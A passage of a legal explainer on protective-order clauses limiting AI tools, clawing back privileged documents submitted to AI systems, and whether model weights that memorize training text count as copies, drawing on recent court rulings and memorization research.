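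The clause she wrote herself lets a party submit confidential information to an AI system only if a contract forbids the provider from storing or using it to train or improve its model. The contract must also forbid disclosure to third parties unless the service cannot work without it, and any third party that receives the information must accept equally strong duties. The party must have the right to have all the confidential information deleted on request. Anyone relying on the clause must keep written proof of these terms.

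The right to delete on request suits a clawback better than the Kansas rule, under which deletion comes at the end of the case, because a clawback notice can arrive years earlier. The duty to keep the contract lets a court read the provider's terms instead of relying on a lawyer's recollection of them.

V2X also wanted to know which AI tool Morgan had used. Morgan said the choice of tool was work product because it would reveal his strategy. The judge agreed that work-product protection can cover a self-represented person's use of AI, but said Morgan had not explained how a product's name would reveal his thinking. He appeared to have already put confidential information into an AI tool, so V2X was entitled to know where that information had gone. The judge gave Morgan ten days to name every platform he had used with it, and gave V2X ten more to say whether it would seek relief.

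A month earlier, however, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused the defendants' request in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026) for all documents and information about the plaintiff's use of AI in the lawsuit, partly because they had no evidence that she had uploaded a confidential document. Together the two rulings suggest that a producing party will do better with a narrow request for the AI tool's name, backed by some sign that the other party uploaded a protected document to it.

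Judge Braswell acknowledged that her clause would bar "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI" from handling confidential information. Business accounts that meet her conditions may cost more than an individual can pay, or be available only to organizations. She asked how people without lawyers would keep up with large firms that can buy better and safer tools. She also warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential. Morgan could still use ordinary AI for work that did not involve submitting confidential information.

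That warning conflicts with the lesson of *Jeffries*. An order that covers only marked documents leaves people without lawyers freer to use cheap tools, but it misses a privileged memo that nobody noticed. Extending the order to every document protects that memo, but the burden falls mostly on the side with less money. In *Fiorito*, *Warner* and *Morgan*, the person most affected by the restriction had no lawyer.

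### Deletion, certification and notice

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas revised its form order on December 31, 2025, to include an optional paragraph on AI. Under that paragraph, a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that it can delete the information when the case ends, that no unauthorized person can see the information or the results, and that the tool runs in a secure environment. The paragraph doesn't mention training, so a party might comply even if a provider trains an adapter on the documents, as long as the party can delete both the documents and the adapter afterwards.

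Another paragraph, which covers clean-up at the end of a case, lets lawyers keep their own work product if it does not copy "verbatim substantial portions" of the confidential documents. An AI-generated summary could qualify. So might an adapter, if the firm could show that it had not memorized long passages. A separate optional paragraph, which doubles as a Rule 502(d) order, requires the recipient to return a privileged document on request, even if it disputes the claim of privilege. But that paragraph refers only to returning information or documents, so a firm could return a memo and overlook an AI-generated summary of it.

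The agreed orders of mid-2026 require more. In *Hoskins*, defense lawyers must notify the government in writing and receive its acknowledgment before they put any material into an AI tool. They must also certify that the tool does not keep or use the material for training, and that they will delete it at the end. *A.I. Protective Order—Again* (Berman, 2026) covers three June orders. One of them, *Orechovesky*, names a few approved products. Any other tool must keep data from different customers and matters separate, purge uploads on a known schedule or when the case ends, and track who has had access.

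| Order | Training | Deletion | Certification or records | Notice to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stansfield* | Banned | – | – | – |
| *Jeffries* | Only a tool used solely for the case | At the end of the case | – | Yes, with a chance to object |
| *Morgan* | Banned by contract | On request | Written proof of contract terms | – |
| Kansas form | Not mentioned | At the end of the case | – | Parties discuss AI tools when drafting |
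| *Hoskins* | Banned | At the end of the case | Certification by defense lawyers | Yes, before use |
| *Orechovesky* | Banned | On a schedule or at the end | Access tracking; verification of unlisted tools | Yes, for unlisted tools |

(A dash means that the reported clause makes no such demand.)

Of these demands, only a ban on training keeps the memo out of the model's weights. Deletion removes stored text, and notice lets the producing party know where to look. Certification requires a recipient to check the tool before using it, but the recipient can vouch only for what it knows.

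### *Airbnb v. Tillman*: when reading a file means submitting it

A dispute over the Kansas paragraph showed how hard certification can be. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes Judge Jennifer Wieland's December 2, 2026 ruling in Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. The form required anyone who intended to submit confidential information to an AI tool to ensure the three safeguards. The parties had made it stricter by requiring that person to certify the safeguards to the other side in writing first.

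Airbnb produced marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential files. In April it reminded Tillman of the procedure for "uploading" its documents to AI, and he promised to comply. At his deposition in July, he said he had used ChatGPT to help draft nearly every document he filed or sent in the case. But he said that "nothing has been uploaded" because Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive. When Airbnb's lawyers pressed him, he acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

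In August he explained that he kept all the case files in one folder and let Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, open that folder when it worked on the lawsuit. Such an agent acts on the user's computer, but its model usually runs on the provider's servers. The agent then has to send the text it reads to those servers, even though the file itself stays on the user's drive.

Judge Wieland said at a September conference that she could not accept "under any read of the English language" that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. In October she temporarily barred both sides from giving AI platforms access to each other's confidential information. Tillman then proposed a definition under which a program submits a local file if the program intentionally selects, retrieves, indexes or reviews that file. She found the change unnecessary and noted that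 Tillman's own definition would have covered what he did.

She held that he had violated the order by giving Codex access without first certifying the safeguards, whether or not the files had trained a model. She permanently barred him from using AI to read or review Airbnb's confidential material, set deadlines through December 31 for moving it out of his tools' reach, and awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings it had helped him write. Moving the files prevents further reading but does not retrieve text that Codex has already sent to its provider.

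Even if Tillman had tried, he could not have certified, as the clause required, that he could delete all the confidential information from the tool. He said he could erase his own folder and saved outputs, but that he "cannot independently certify" how the provider's retention and backup systems work. He had at least a business-level account throughout the federal case, so paying for a better product had not solved this. A large law firm would have the same problem unless its contract let it inspect those systems. Otherwise, its certificate would depend on the provider's word, much like the general assurances of deletion that the Supreme Court of Canada distrusted in *Celanese*.

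### What a sound clause should contain

A clause meant to support clawbacks should cover every document produced, whether or not it is marked confidential. *Tillman* shows why the clause should cover giving an AI system access to a document, not just uploading it. A ban on uploading, like the one in *Warner*, leaves room for the argument Tillman made. The clause should also cover summaries and other outputs, since these can contain the memo's advice even after the memo is gone.

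The order should require a contract that bars the provider from training shared models on the documents. If the parties allow an adapter, it should be used in only one case, and the clause should require the recipient to sequester or delete the adapter if it was trained on a privileged document. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* recommends specifying safeguards instead of product names, because products change. Notice should still name the product and type of account, so that a producing party that discovers a mistake knows which provider holds the document.

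Deletion should be available both when a clawback notice arrives and at the end of the case. The provider should state in writing how long logs and backups last, since it can see its own systems. The recipient should certify what it controls and record what it submitted, when, and under which settings. The producing party must preserve the document during a privilege dispute, so deleting it from the AI system need not destroy the only copy available to the judge.

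Another court's order can override even a clear right to delete. In May 2025 a New York federal court told OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) reports that the duty to preserve new logs had ended by October, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside. A clause should therefore require the recipient to ask for the data to be sequestered when the provider cannot lawfully delete it, and to tell the producing party.

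The wording also matters if training has already happened. If a contract promises to delete "inputs", "customer data" or "confidential information", a provider can delete every stored conversation and say it has kept that promise, because the weights are not the text the customer submitted. *Orechovesky* goes further and treats any AI model developed with confidential material as confidential material itself. That could restrict an adapter under the recipient's control, but it doesn't bind the owner of a shared model who never agreed to it. A promise to remove a document's influence from the weights also doesn't provide a method for doing so.

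## First steps when a privileged document has reached an AI system

Once a privileged document has reached an AI system, the holder of the privilege has to act quickly, even before it knows where the document went. A court deciding whether the mistaken disclosure waived privilege will consider how promptly the holder acted, and deleting the stored text is enough only until a model is trained on it.

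### Five steps, in order

1. **Notify the receiving party.** The holder sends its Rule 26(b)(5)(B) notice. The same letter should ask whether any AI system has had access to the document, because the holder usually has no other way to find out. It should also ask the recipient to switch off automatic deletion of logs.
2. **Stop further submission.** The recipient stops uploading the document, disconnects AI agents from any folder that contains it (the problem in *Airbnb v. Tillman*) and pauses scheduled indexing or training. It should also close any conversation that includes the document, since chat systems commonly resend earlier messages to the model with each new question.
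3. **Identify the tool and the type of account.** The holder needs the product's name, the plan, the training setting on the day of submission and the name of the person who used it. *Morgan v. V2X* supports a demand for the tool's name if there are signs that someone submitted protected material.
4. **Ask the provider to keep the document out of future training.** The request should cover data sets that the provider has assembled but not yet used, as well as the stored conversation.
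5. **Find every other place where the document may lie.** For each place, the recipient records who controls it and what would prove deletion there.

The provider needs to know which text to exclude, but sending it the document would create another copy. The account name, the time of submission and the conversation's identifier may be enough to identify the text. For an uploaded file, the parties can also use a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and nobody can read the text from it. But changing one character changes the hash, so the provider can't use it to find a memo pasted into a chat window.

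Many providers will deal only with their own customer, so the recipient should make the request and forward the provider's reply to the privilege holder. The request is still needed if the recipient switches off training in the account settings, because that change may apply only to later conversations.

Nobody should check for the document by typing passages from it into the same tool, because that would submit them again. Tests also create evidence that may have to be produced in court proceedings. *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a December 2025 ruling on prompts from a party's investigation of an AI system. Because the party planned to have witnesses testify about the investigation, the court ordered it to produce all the investigation's prompts and outputs from after the lawsuit began, including failed attempts.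 Prompts that lawyers had drafted but no testifying witness had used stayed protected. A holder that tests an opponent's AI tool should therefore keep a record of every attempt from the start.

### Where the document may lie

A search of the AI product alone will miss some copies. Cox and Dabdoub warn that AI material can be stored in places missing from a company's data map, such as personal devices, browser histories, exported PDFs and the vendor's logs.

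| Place | Who controls it | What deletion means there | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | User and provider | Removing the conversation, its attachments and anything the tool saved from it for later chats | Provider's deletion log, with the conversation's identifier and the time |
| Exports and devices | Recipient, its staff and experts | Removing downloads, summaries and browser copies | Sworn account of who searched which devices |
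| Backups | Provider or its hosting company | Letting the backup expire and blocking its restoration until then | Backup schedule and expiry date |
| Retrieval store | Recipient or the tool's provider | Removing the file, the passages cut from it and their index entries | Store's log, and a search by document number that finds nothing |
| Adapter | Whoever had it trained | Deleting the adapter and its saved versions | List of training files and a log of the deletion |
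| Training set | Provider | Removing the text from data that later runs will use | Dated data lists from before and after |
| Shared model | Provider | No entry to delete; the provider must alter or replace the weights | Training record showing whether a run used the document |
| Models trained on another model's outputs | Provider or another company | The same as for a shared model, once someone has traced the outputs | Record of which model generated the training text, and when |

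The case in the last row is the hardest to trace. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers. If those answers repeated the memo's advice, the new model could learn the advice without being trained on the memo itself. A search of the new model's training data for the memo's exact words might miss a paraphrase.

### The memo in versions A, B and C

In version A, the private tool, the opponent's administrator looks up the memo by its document number and blocks access to the file and its index entries. The administrator then searches the logs for every answer that drew on the memo. Someone outside the trial team should do this work, so that the clean-up doesn't expose the memo to more of that team. The provider confirms in writing that it has not trained on the production and says when its backups will expire.

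In version B, the opponent detaches the adapter, locks it away with its saved versions and goes back to the unmodified model. It also blocks the memo in the folder that supplied the training files, so that the next adapter doesn't learn from it too. The opponent then checks the list of training files, because software may have skipped the memo, for instance as an unreadable scan. If the memo is not on the list, the opponent can put the adapter back into use. Otherwise, it can train a replacement on the other 399,999 documents, but it should keep the original adapter for now because the judge may decide that the memo was never privileged.

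In Version C, the consumer service, the options depend on dates that only the provider knows. Suppose the lawyer pasted the memo four days after the production and the clawback notice arrived on day 21. If the provider has not yet gathered that month's conversations for training, it can exclude the memo, and the shared model will never be trained on it. If it has gathered them but not started training, it can still remove the memo from the data set. Once a training run has used the memo, excluding it protects only later models.

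A document submitted to an AI system was not necessarily used for training, however. The account's settings may have excluded it, and a provider may filter or sample conversations before using them. The provider's training records can establish whether the document was used. Without them, the company would have to fall back on statistical tests of the model.

### Who submitted it, and is it still privileged?

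None of these steps decides whether the document is still privileged. That depends largely on who gave it to the AI system.

The risk is greatest when the privilege holder submits the document itself. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors, used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to prepare reports on his possible defense after he received a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither lawyer-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. The exchanges were also not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic used what users typed for training and could disclose it to third parties.

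Heppner's lawyers also suggested that the documents contained information they had given him, which makes the documents more like the settlement memo. Judge Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if the information was privileged, Heppner had given up the privilege by sharing it with an AI company, as he would have by telling any other outsider. The judge relied on what the policy allowed and made no finding that Anthropic had trained on these documents. On this reasoning, removing the information from a model later would not revive the privilege, because Heppner lost it when he typed the information in.

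Rakoff left open the possibility that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an outside professional who helps a lawyer sometimes does. The National Law Review considers the most important case to be a represented client who uses a business AI tool at their lawyer's direction, and says this case is unresolved.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the defendants argued that Sohyon Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan disagreed on February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court. Patti reasoned that this kind of waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons." This reasoning is weaker authority than the quotation suggests, because he gave it as an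 alternative ground after denying the defendants' request as untimely. They had filed it 18 days after discovery closed. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) adds that he did not address lawyer-client privilege.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the company's own finance director had pasted the settlement memo into a consumer chatbot. The memo would lose its lawyer-client privilege under *Heppner* but keep its work-product protection under *Warner*, because the provider is not the company's adversary. Rakoff's work-product ruling would not change this, because it depended on Heppner having prepared the documents himself, whereas outside lawyers wrote the memo.

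Judges disagree about whether a party's own preparation counts as work product when no lawyer asked for it. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), the judge in *Morgan* distinguished *Heppner* because the civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, a civil ruling from Judge Rakoff's district that reached the opposite conclusion from his on work product.

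*Warner* is less reassuring if the provider trains a shared model on the document, because an adversary can use the same model. Patti did not discuss that possibility. A model is unlikely to reproduce a two-page memo that appeared once in its training data, but the privilege holder would need evidence that this particular model can't.

The holder is in a much better position when the opponent submits the document, because the privilege belongs to the client and an opponent can't waive it. Unlike the man in *Heppner*, who chose to share his own information, the company in the memo example never chose to give anything to an AI provider. Its only disclosure was the mistaken production, which Rule 502 covers.

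A vendor's mistake falls between the two. Privilege normally still covers documents that the holder gives to a vendor hired to host or screen them. If the vendor breaks its contract by putting them into a consumer tool, the holder can say that it never authorized the disclosure. The opponent will then ask how the holder chose and supervised the vendor, and a signed ban on training would help the holder answer. If the vendor works for the opponent, the opponent passed the document on and must take reasonable steps to retrieve it.

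### A training run discovered late

Suppose in version C the company sends its clawback notice the day after it discovers the mistake. The opponent returns its copies and does not mention AI. Four months later, a witness reveals that one of the opponent's lawyers pasted the memo into a consumer AI account, and the provider confirms that the memo was used in a training run. Without a Rule 502(d) order, the company would have to satisfy Rule 502(b).

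The late discovery should not defeat the company's claim. The company had to correct the mistaken production promptly, and it did so within a day. Courts generally measure delay from when the holder learned of the disclosure. But the company should also respond promptly once it learns about the training. If it waits another two months to contact the provider, it invites the argument that it did not take reasonable steps. That argument is stronger if the company knew that the opponent used AI and never asked about the memo, because the advisory committee expected holders to follow up obvious signs of a mistake. The first letter should therefore ask whether the opponent put the memo into an AI system.

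The opponent might also argue that the company took too few precautions because it never asked for a limit on AI in the protective order. A judge might give this some weight now that such clauses are common. But the rule concerns steps to prevent disclosure, and an AI clause would not have stopped the company from producing the memo. It would only have limited what happened to the memo afterward, which bears on the extent of the disclosure.

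Rule 502(b) is less helpful to a privilege holder that submits its own document. The rule applies to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it does not cover an employee who pastes legal advice into a chatbot at home.

### What a 502(d) order covers

A 502(d) order can protect the privilege in a document that an AI provider is using, but it can't stop the provider from using it. The rule covers disclosure "connected with the litigation," which probably includes an opponent uploading a memo to an AI system to prepare its case. If a supplier later obtained the memo's advice from the shared model, it could not argue that the upload had waived the privilege. But the provider could go on storing the memo and training on it unless a contract or another order prevented this.

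A 502(d) order should expressly cover submission to an AI system, because an order that protects only documents "produced" in the case leaves room to argue that submission is not production. The law firm Fredrikson recommends a 502(d) order as a safety net in case someone accidentally puts privileged material through an AI platform, but warns that the order does not authorize anyone to do so.

### Deleting and preserving

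Deleting the document everywhere can destroy evidence that both sides need. The logs may be the only proof of whether anyone saw the memo's advice, and a recipient that erases them can offer only the kind of unsupported assurance that failed in *Celanese*. Logs can matter for other reasons too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling on an expert witness whose team had used AI to pick the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record.

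A court may also forbid a provider to delete data, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright feared that users were deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On May 13, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the logs, even where a privacy law called for deletion. If someone had pasted a privileged memo into a consumer account that June and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would still have kept a record of it in separate storage. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October, but the record from June would have stayed in storage.

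Conversations that a provider keeps can reach other litigants. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Rakoff noted in *Heppner* that Stein had found users had no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to the platform. Removing identifying details would not necessarily remove legal advice, and if an opponent had pasted a company's memo into a conversation, the company might never learn that the memo was in the sample.

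Some businesses avoid the problem with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. This leaves little for a holder to claw back. In May 2026 Akin Gump told companies that courts were requiring such policies in protective orders. But in December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did. They should also examine whether a choice to use zero data retention was reasonable, and may ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

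The DOJ memo does not govern civil clawbacks. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Even so, a company whose AI provider keeps nothing would be wise to keep its own log of each document's number, the time, the account, its settings and who received the answer. The log need not contain privileged text, and it would help trace a document after a mistaken production.

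### Sequestration as a way to do both

A recipient can avoid the conflict by sequestering the document instead of destroying it, which Rule 26(b)(5)(B) allows. In *Heppner*, which involved AI records, the government and the defense agreed that the government would set the disputed documents apart and not inspect them until the judge ruled on privilege. Heppner lost, and prosecutors could then read the documents, which were still intact. If he had won, they would not have seen his strategy.

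The same approach works for a document in an AI system. The provider or recipient exports the conversation, the file and the relevant logs into an encrypted package, gives it to a neutral custodian, and then removes the live copies and the training-set entry and blocks anyone from restoring the backups. The package should record who made it, when, and what it contains, so that nobody has to open it to check. If the judge upholds the privilege, the custodian destroys the package or returns it to the privilege holder, unless a court still needs the evidence. If the judge rejects the claim, the recipient gets its material back. Where another court's order prevents deletion, the provider can keep the data in a locked store that its training systems cannot reach.

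An adapter can also go into the package. A shared model is harder to sequester, because sequestering a checkpoint preserves the evidence but leaves the working model in use. Whether the model's provider must do more depends partly on whether the weights count as a copy of the document.

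## Whether a trained model holds a copy of the document

Rule 26(b)(5)(B) covers the privileged document and "any copies" the receiving party has. A file in a retrieval store is plainly a copy. Model weights are harder to classify because they contain no readable text, but a model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. Whether a particular model can reproduce a particular text is a question of fact that an expert can test.

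### Measuring memorization

Researchers usually test for memorization by giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it continues with the rest. They often use 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the passage to match.

A single attempt proves little, because a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random. It may miss a passage on one attempt and produce it on the next. Researchers therefore calculate how likely the whole passage is:

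probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it.

Suppose an expert prompts a model with the memo's words "we recommend settling for any sum below", and the next three tokens in the memo are "$", "3" and "million". A model trained on the memo might give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.51, so it would complete the sentence correctly in about half of all attempts. A similar model trained without the memo might give 0.8, 0.05 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.028, or about one correct completion in 36 attempts. Because a model can produce a short answer like this by chance, the evidence of learning is the difference between the two results.

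A model is less likely to reproduce a long passage by chance than a short one. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the passage 61 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token the figure is 0.5 percent, and at 0.5 per token it is about one in a quadrillion. A model that produces 50 tokens of the memo even once in 200 attempts has almost certainly learned them, unless they are standard wording that appears in many other documents.

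The expert can calculate, without repeated prompting, how often a model would reproduce a passage exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that one pass through the model gives the probability of an exact match, which equals the success rate expected over many attempts. This method requires the model's token probabilities, so someone who has only a chat window must prompt repeatedly and count the matches.

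Exact matching also misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Even a test that allows five edits would miss a full paraphrase, which could reveal just as much of a lawyer's advice.

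### Why models memorize some texts and not others

In the book studies, how much a single model had memorized varied widely from book to book. The 2025 study tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a collection that developers have used for training. Even the largest models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Knowing which model a lawyer used therefore isn't enough to tell whether it can reproduce her opponent's memo.

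The amount of text that can be extracted from a model depends heavily on the model's size. In the 2026 study, researchers could extract about 1.2 percent of the tested passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the smallest of three models and about 20 percent from the largest, Llama 2 70B. For Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, the rate never exceeded about 0.3 percent.

A model's tendency to reproduce a sequence rises faster than the number of times the sequence appears in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. An earlier study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021), recovered an 87-character string that came from a single document but appeared ten times within it. That result therefore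 doesn't show that a passage appearing once in a single memo could be recovered.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are less likely to retain text they saw early in training. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski et al., 2022) found that models can forget such text, but *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) found that the order of training texts had little effect on which ones a model memorized. A provider therefore can't assume that later training has erased a memo.

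A model can memorize unusual text without seeing it many times. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports an expert's warning that removing duplicates does not guarantee protection, because models also memorize text for other reasons, such as novelty. It gives no figure for this effect. A privileged memo is likely to combine standard legal phrases with unusual names and amounts, and its owner most wants to protect the unusual parts.

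### One memo or sixty copies

In version C, the consumer service, the shared model may have trained on the two-page memo once. On this evidence, it probably can't reproduce long passages of the memo. A short, distinctive detail such as the settlement figure is harder to rule out. Newer models can also be much larger than the ones in these studies.

Suppose a director had pasted the memo into an e-mail, all twelve messages in the resulting thread quoted it, and five people kept the thread. The production would then contain 60 copies of the memo's text. Comparing hashes would not catch them, because each e-mail is a different file. If the opponent submits the thread too, the risk of memorization could rise by much more than a factor of 60, but Kandpal's models were older and smaller, so their results don't establish an exact multiple. A clawback notice that lists only the memo would leave all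 60 copies in the data.

The adapter in version B is more likely to hold a copy, because developers often train an adapter on the same small collection several times. Three passes over 60 copies would expose it to the memo's text 180 times. Its small size is little protection. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that held for adapters, which the study did not test, the 65,536 numbers in one pair of thin grids could hold about 29 kilobytes, and an adapter usually has many such pairs. The memo is about 6 kilobytes of plain text.

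### Wording, facts, strategy and statistical influence

A model that can't reproduce a privileged document may still have learned from it. The legal question is what the model retained, because privilege covers a communication but not the underlying facts.

| What the model retains | Example from the memo | Does privilege protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Whole sentences | Yes |
| Facts | The date a shipment left the warehouse | No, though the opponent must learn it from another source |
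| Legal strategy | The main defense is weak; settle below $3 million | Yes, in any wording |
| Slight statistical influence | Tiny changes in the probability of many words | No, because it reveals no communication |

The $3 million figure is the substance of the lawyers' advice, so it belongs with the strategy even though it looks like a fact. By contrast, the opponent may ask a witness for the shipping date, as Canada Post could in *Euclide Cormier*, but the ban on use still prevents it from taking the date from the memo.

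Strategy is the hardest of the four to find in a model. Gray and Smith distinguish information that appears in the training data from latent information, which a model can derive by combining texts. The memo might advise settling for less than the company's insurance reserve, and a spreadsheet that the company properly produced might put that reserve at $3 million. A model trained on both could derive the company's $3 million settlement ceiling, although neither document states it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can remove a document from the training data but can't target patterns that a model has learned across many documents.

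Every training text changes some of a model's weights. If that were enough to make the model a copy, every model would be a copy of everything in its training data, and a single clawback could require discarding the whole model. But if a privileged document repeatedly changes the model's advice about the dispute, its influence is no longer slight, and the advice reveals the strategy in the document.

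### *GEMA v OpenAI*: a copy in the weights

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within days of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, and it answered with recognizable but altered versions.

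Munich's regional court, LG München I, held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that the models contained copies of the song lyrics. The judges found the lyrics too long and complex for the models to have reproduced them by coincidence. OpenAI argued that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything, and offered a 13-step riddle that made its chatbot assemble lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this showed how little GEMA's questions had revealed about the lyrics.

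German copyright law treats a work as copied if someone has fixed it in a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or with a device. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that scatters an image's data through the file. Nobody could identify which weights held a particular song, but that did not matter to the court. The court also did not need to settle how memorization works, because it was enough that the model could generate recognizable lyrics.

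OpenAI also argued that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn specific content. The court nevertheless prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI has appealed, and the outcome will probably depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

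By then the same court had ruled against Suno, an AI music generator. The order in LG München I (2026) expressly forbids storing the songs "in the form of parameters", meaning weights. GEMA's staff had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but no melody or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and GEMA said it had chosen the most striking result for each. The number of attempts matters because a passage with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing on each attempt has about a 60 percent chance of appearing at least once in 176. Such a result can still be good evidence of memorization if the passage is long, but an ordinary user would rarely see it. An expert in a clawback dispute should therefore report every attempt.

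### *Getty Images v Stability AI*: no copy in the weights

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself but argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The High Court disagreed. In the passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge accepted that training on the photographs had altered the weights, but found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that the weights were purely the product of the patterns it had learned.

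This conflicts with the Munich court's reasoning, but the evidence was also different. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty acknowledged the weights did not store its images. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* adds that Getty apparently could not show nearly identical, clearly memorized output. The London judge therefore never had to classify a model that could reproduce a work on request.

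In December 2025 Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and it was due to argue the appeal in November 2026. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports Getty's argument that the term doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy. Getty could win on that point without disturbing the finding that the weights store no images, so even a reversal might not help someone trying to prove that a model holds a memo.

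### From copyright to a discovery rule

Neither ruling binds an American judge, but the Munich court's practical test fits the discovery rules well. Federal Rule 34, which defines what a party can request, covers data stored in any medium "from which information can be obtained", if necessary after translation into a usable form. A model that reproduces the memo when prompted nearly fits that description. It would be odd if a recipient had to destroy a compressed or encrypted copy but could keep an adapter that reproduces the same text.

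Copyright is too narrow a guide because it protects only expression. A paraphrase that keeps none of the author's wording may be lawful, but such a paraphrase of a legal memo can disclose everything important in it. Copyright is also too broad, because the Munich court thought a copy could exist even if only someone with full access to the weights could extract it. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) allows the recipient to sequester such a copy, so restricting access to it may be enough.

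A party seeking to claw back a privileged document will also often have weaker facts than GEMA had. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and the court could compare them with the chatbot's output. A memo that appeared once in the training data may never appear in the model's answers, which would leave a court no output from which to infer a copy. The London court's description of weights as learned patterns is more persuasive for such a model than for one that reproduces song lyrics.

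The better reading is that a model's weights hold a copy of a document if someone can extract substantial passages from them much more often than from a comparable model that wasn't trained on the document. On that reading, a model can hold a copy of one training document but not another. Version B's adapter probably holds a copy of the e-mail thread if it was trained on the thread repeatedly, and version C's shared model probably doesn't hold a copy of the memo if it was trained on the memo once.

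Even if the shared model held a copy of the memo, the rule covers only copies the recipient "has", and this model belongs to the provider. The company has a stronger argument in the recipient's duty to try to retrieve information it has passed on, which applies whether or not the weights are a copy. The company can therefore insist that the recipient ask the provider to remove the memo's influence. But a recipient with no control over the model may have done all the rule requires once it has asked and pressed for an answer.

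## Ways of removing the document, and what each one removes

An AI provider that agrees to remove the memo can delete the files that contain it, retrain the model without it, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights alone and check the model's answers. More complete removal usually costs more, but in versions A and B of the memo example the most complete option is fairly cheap.

### Deleting stored copies and adapters

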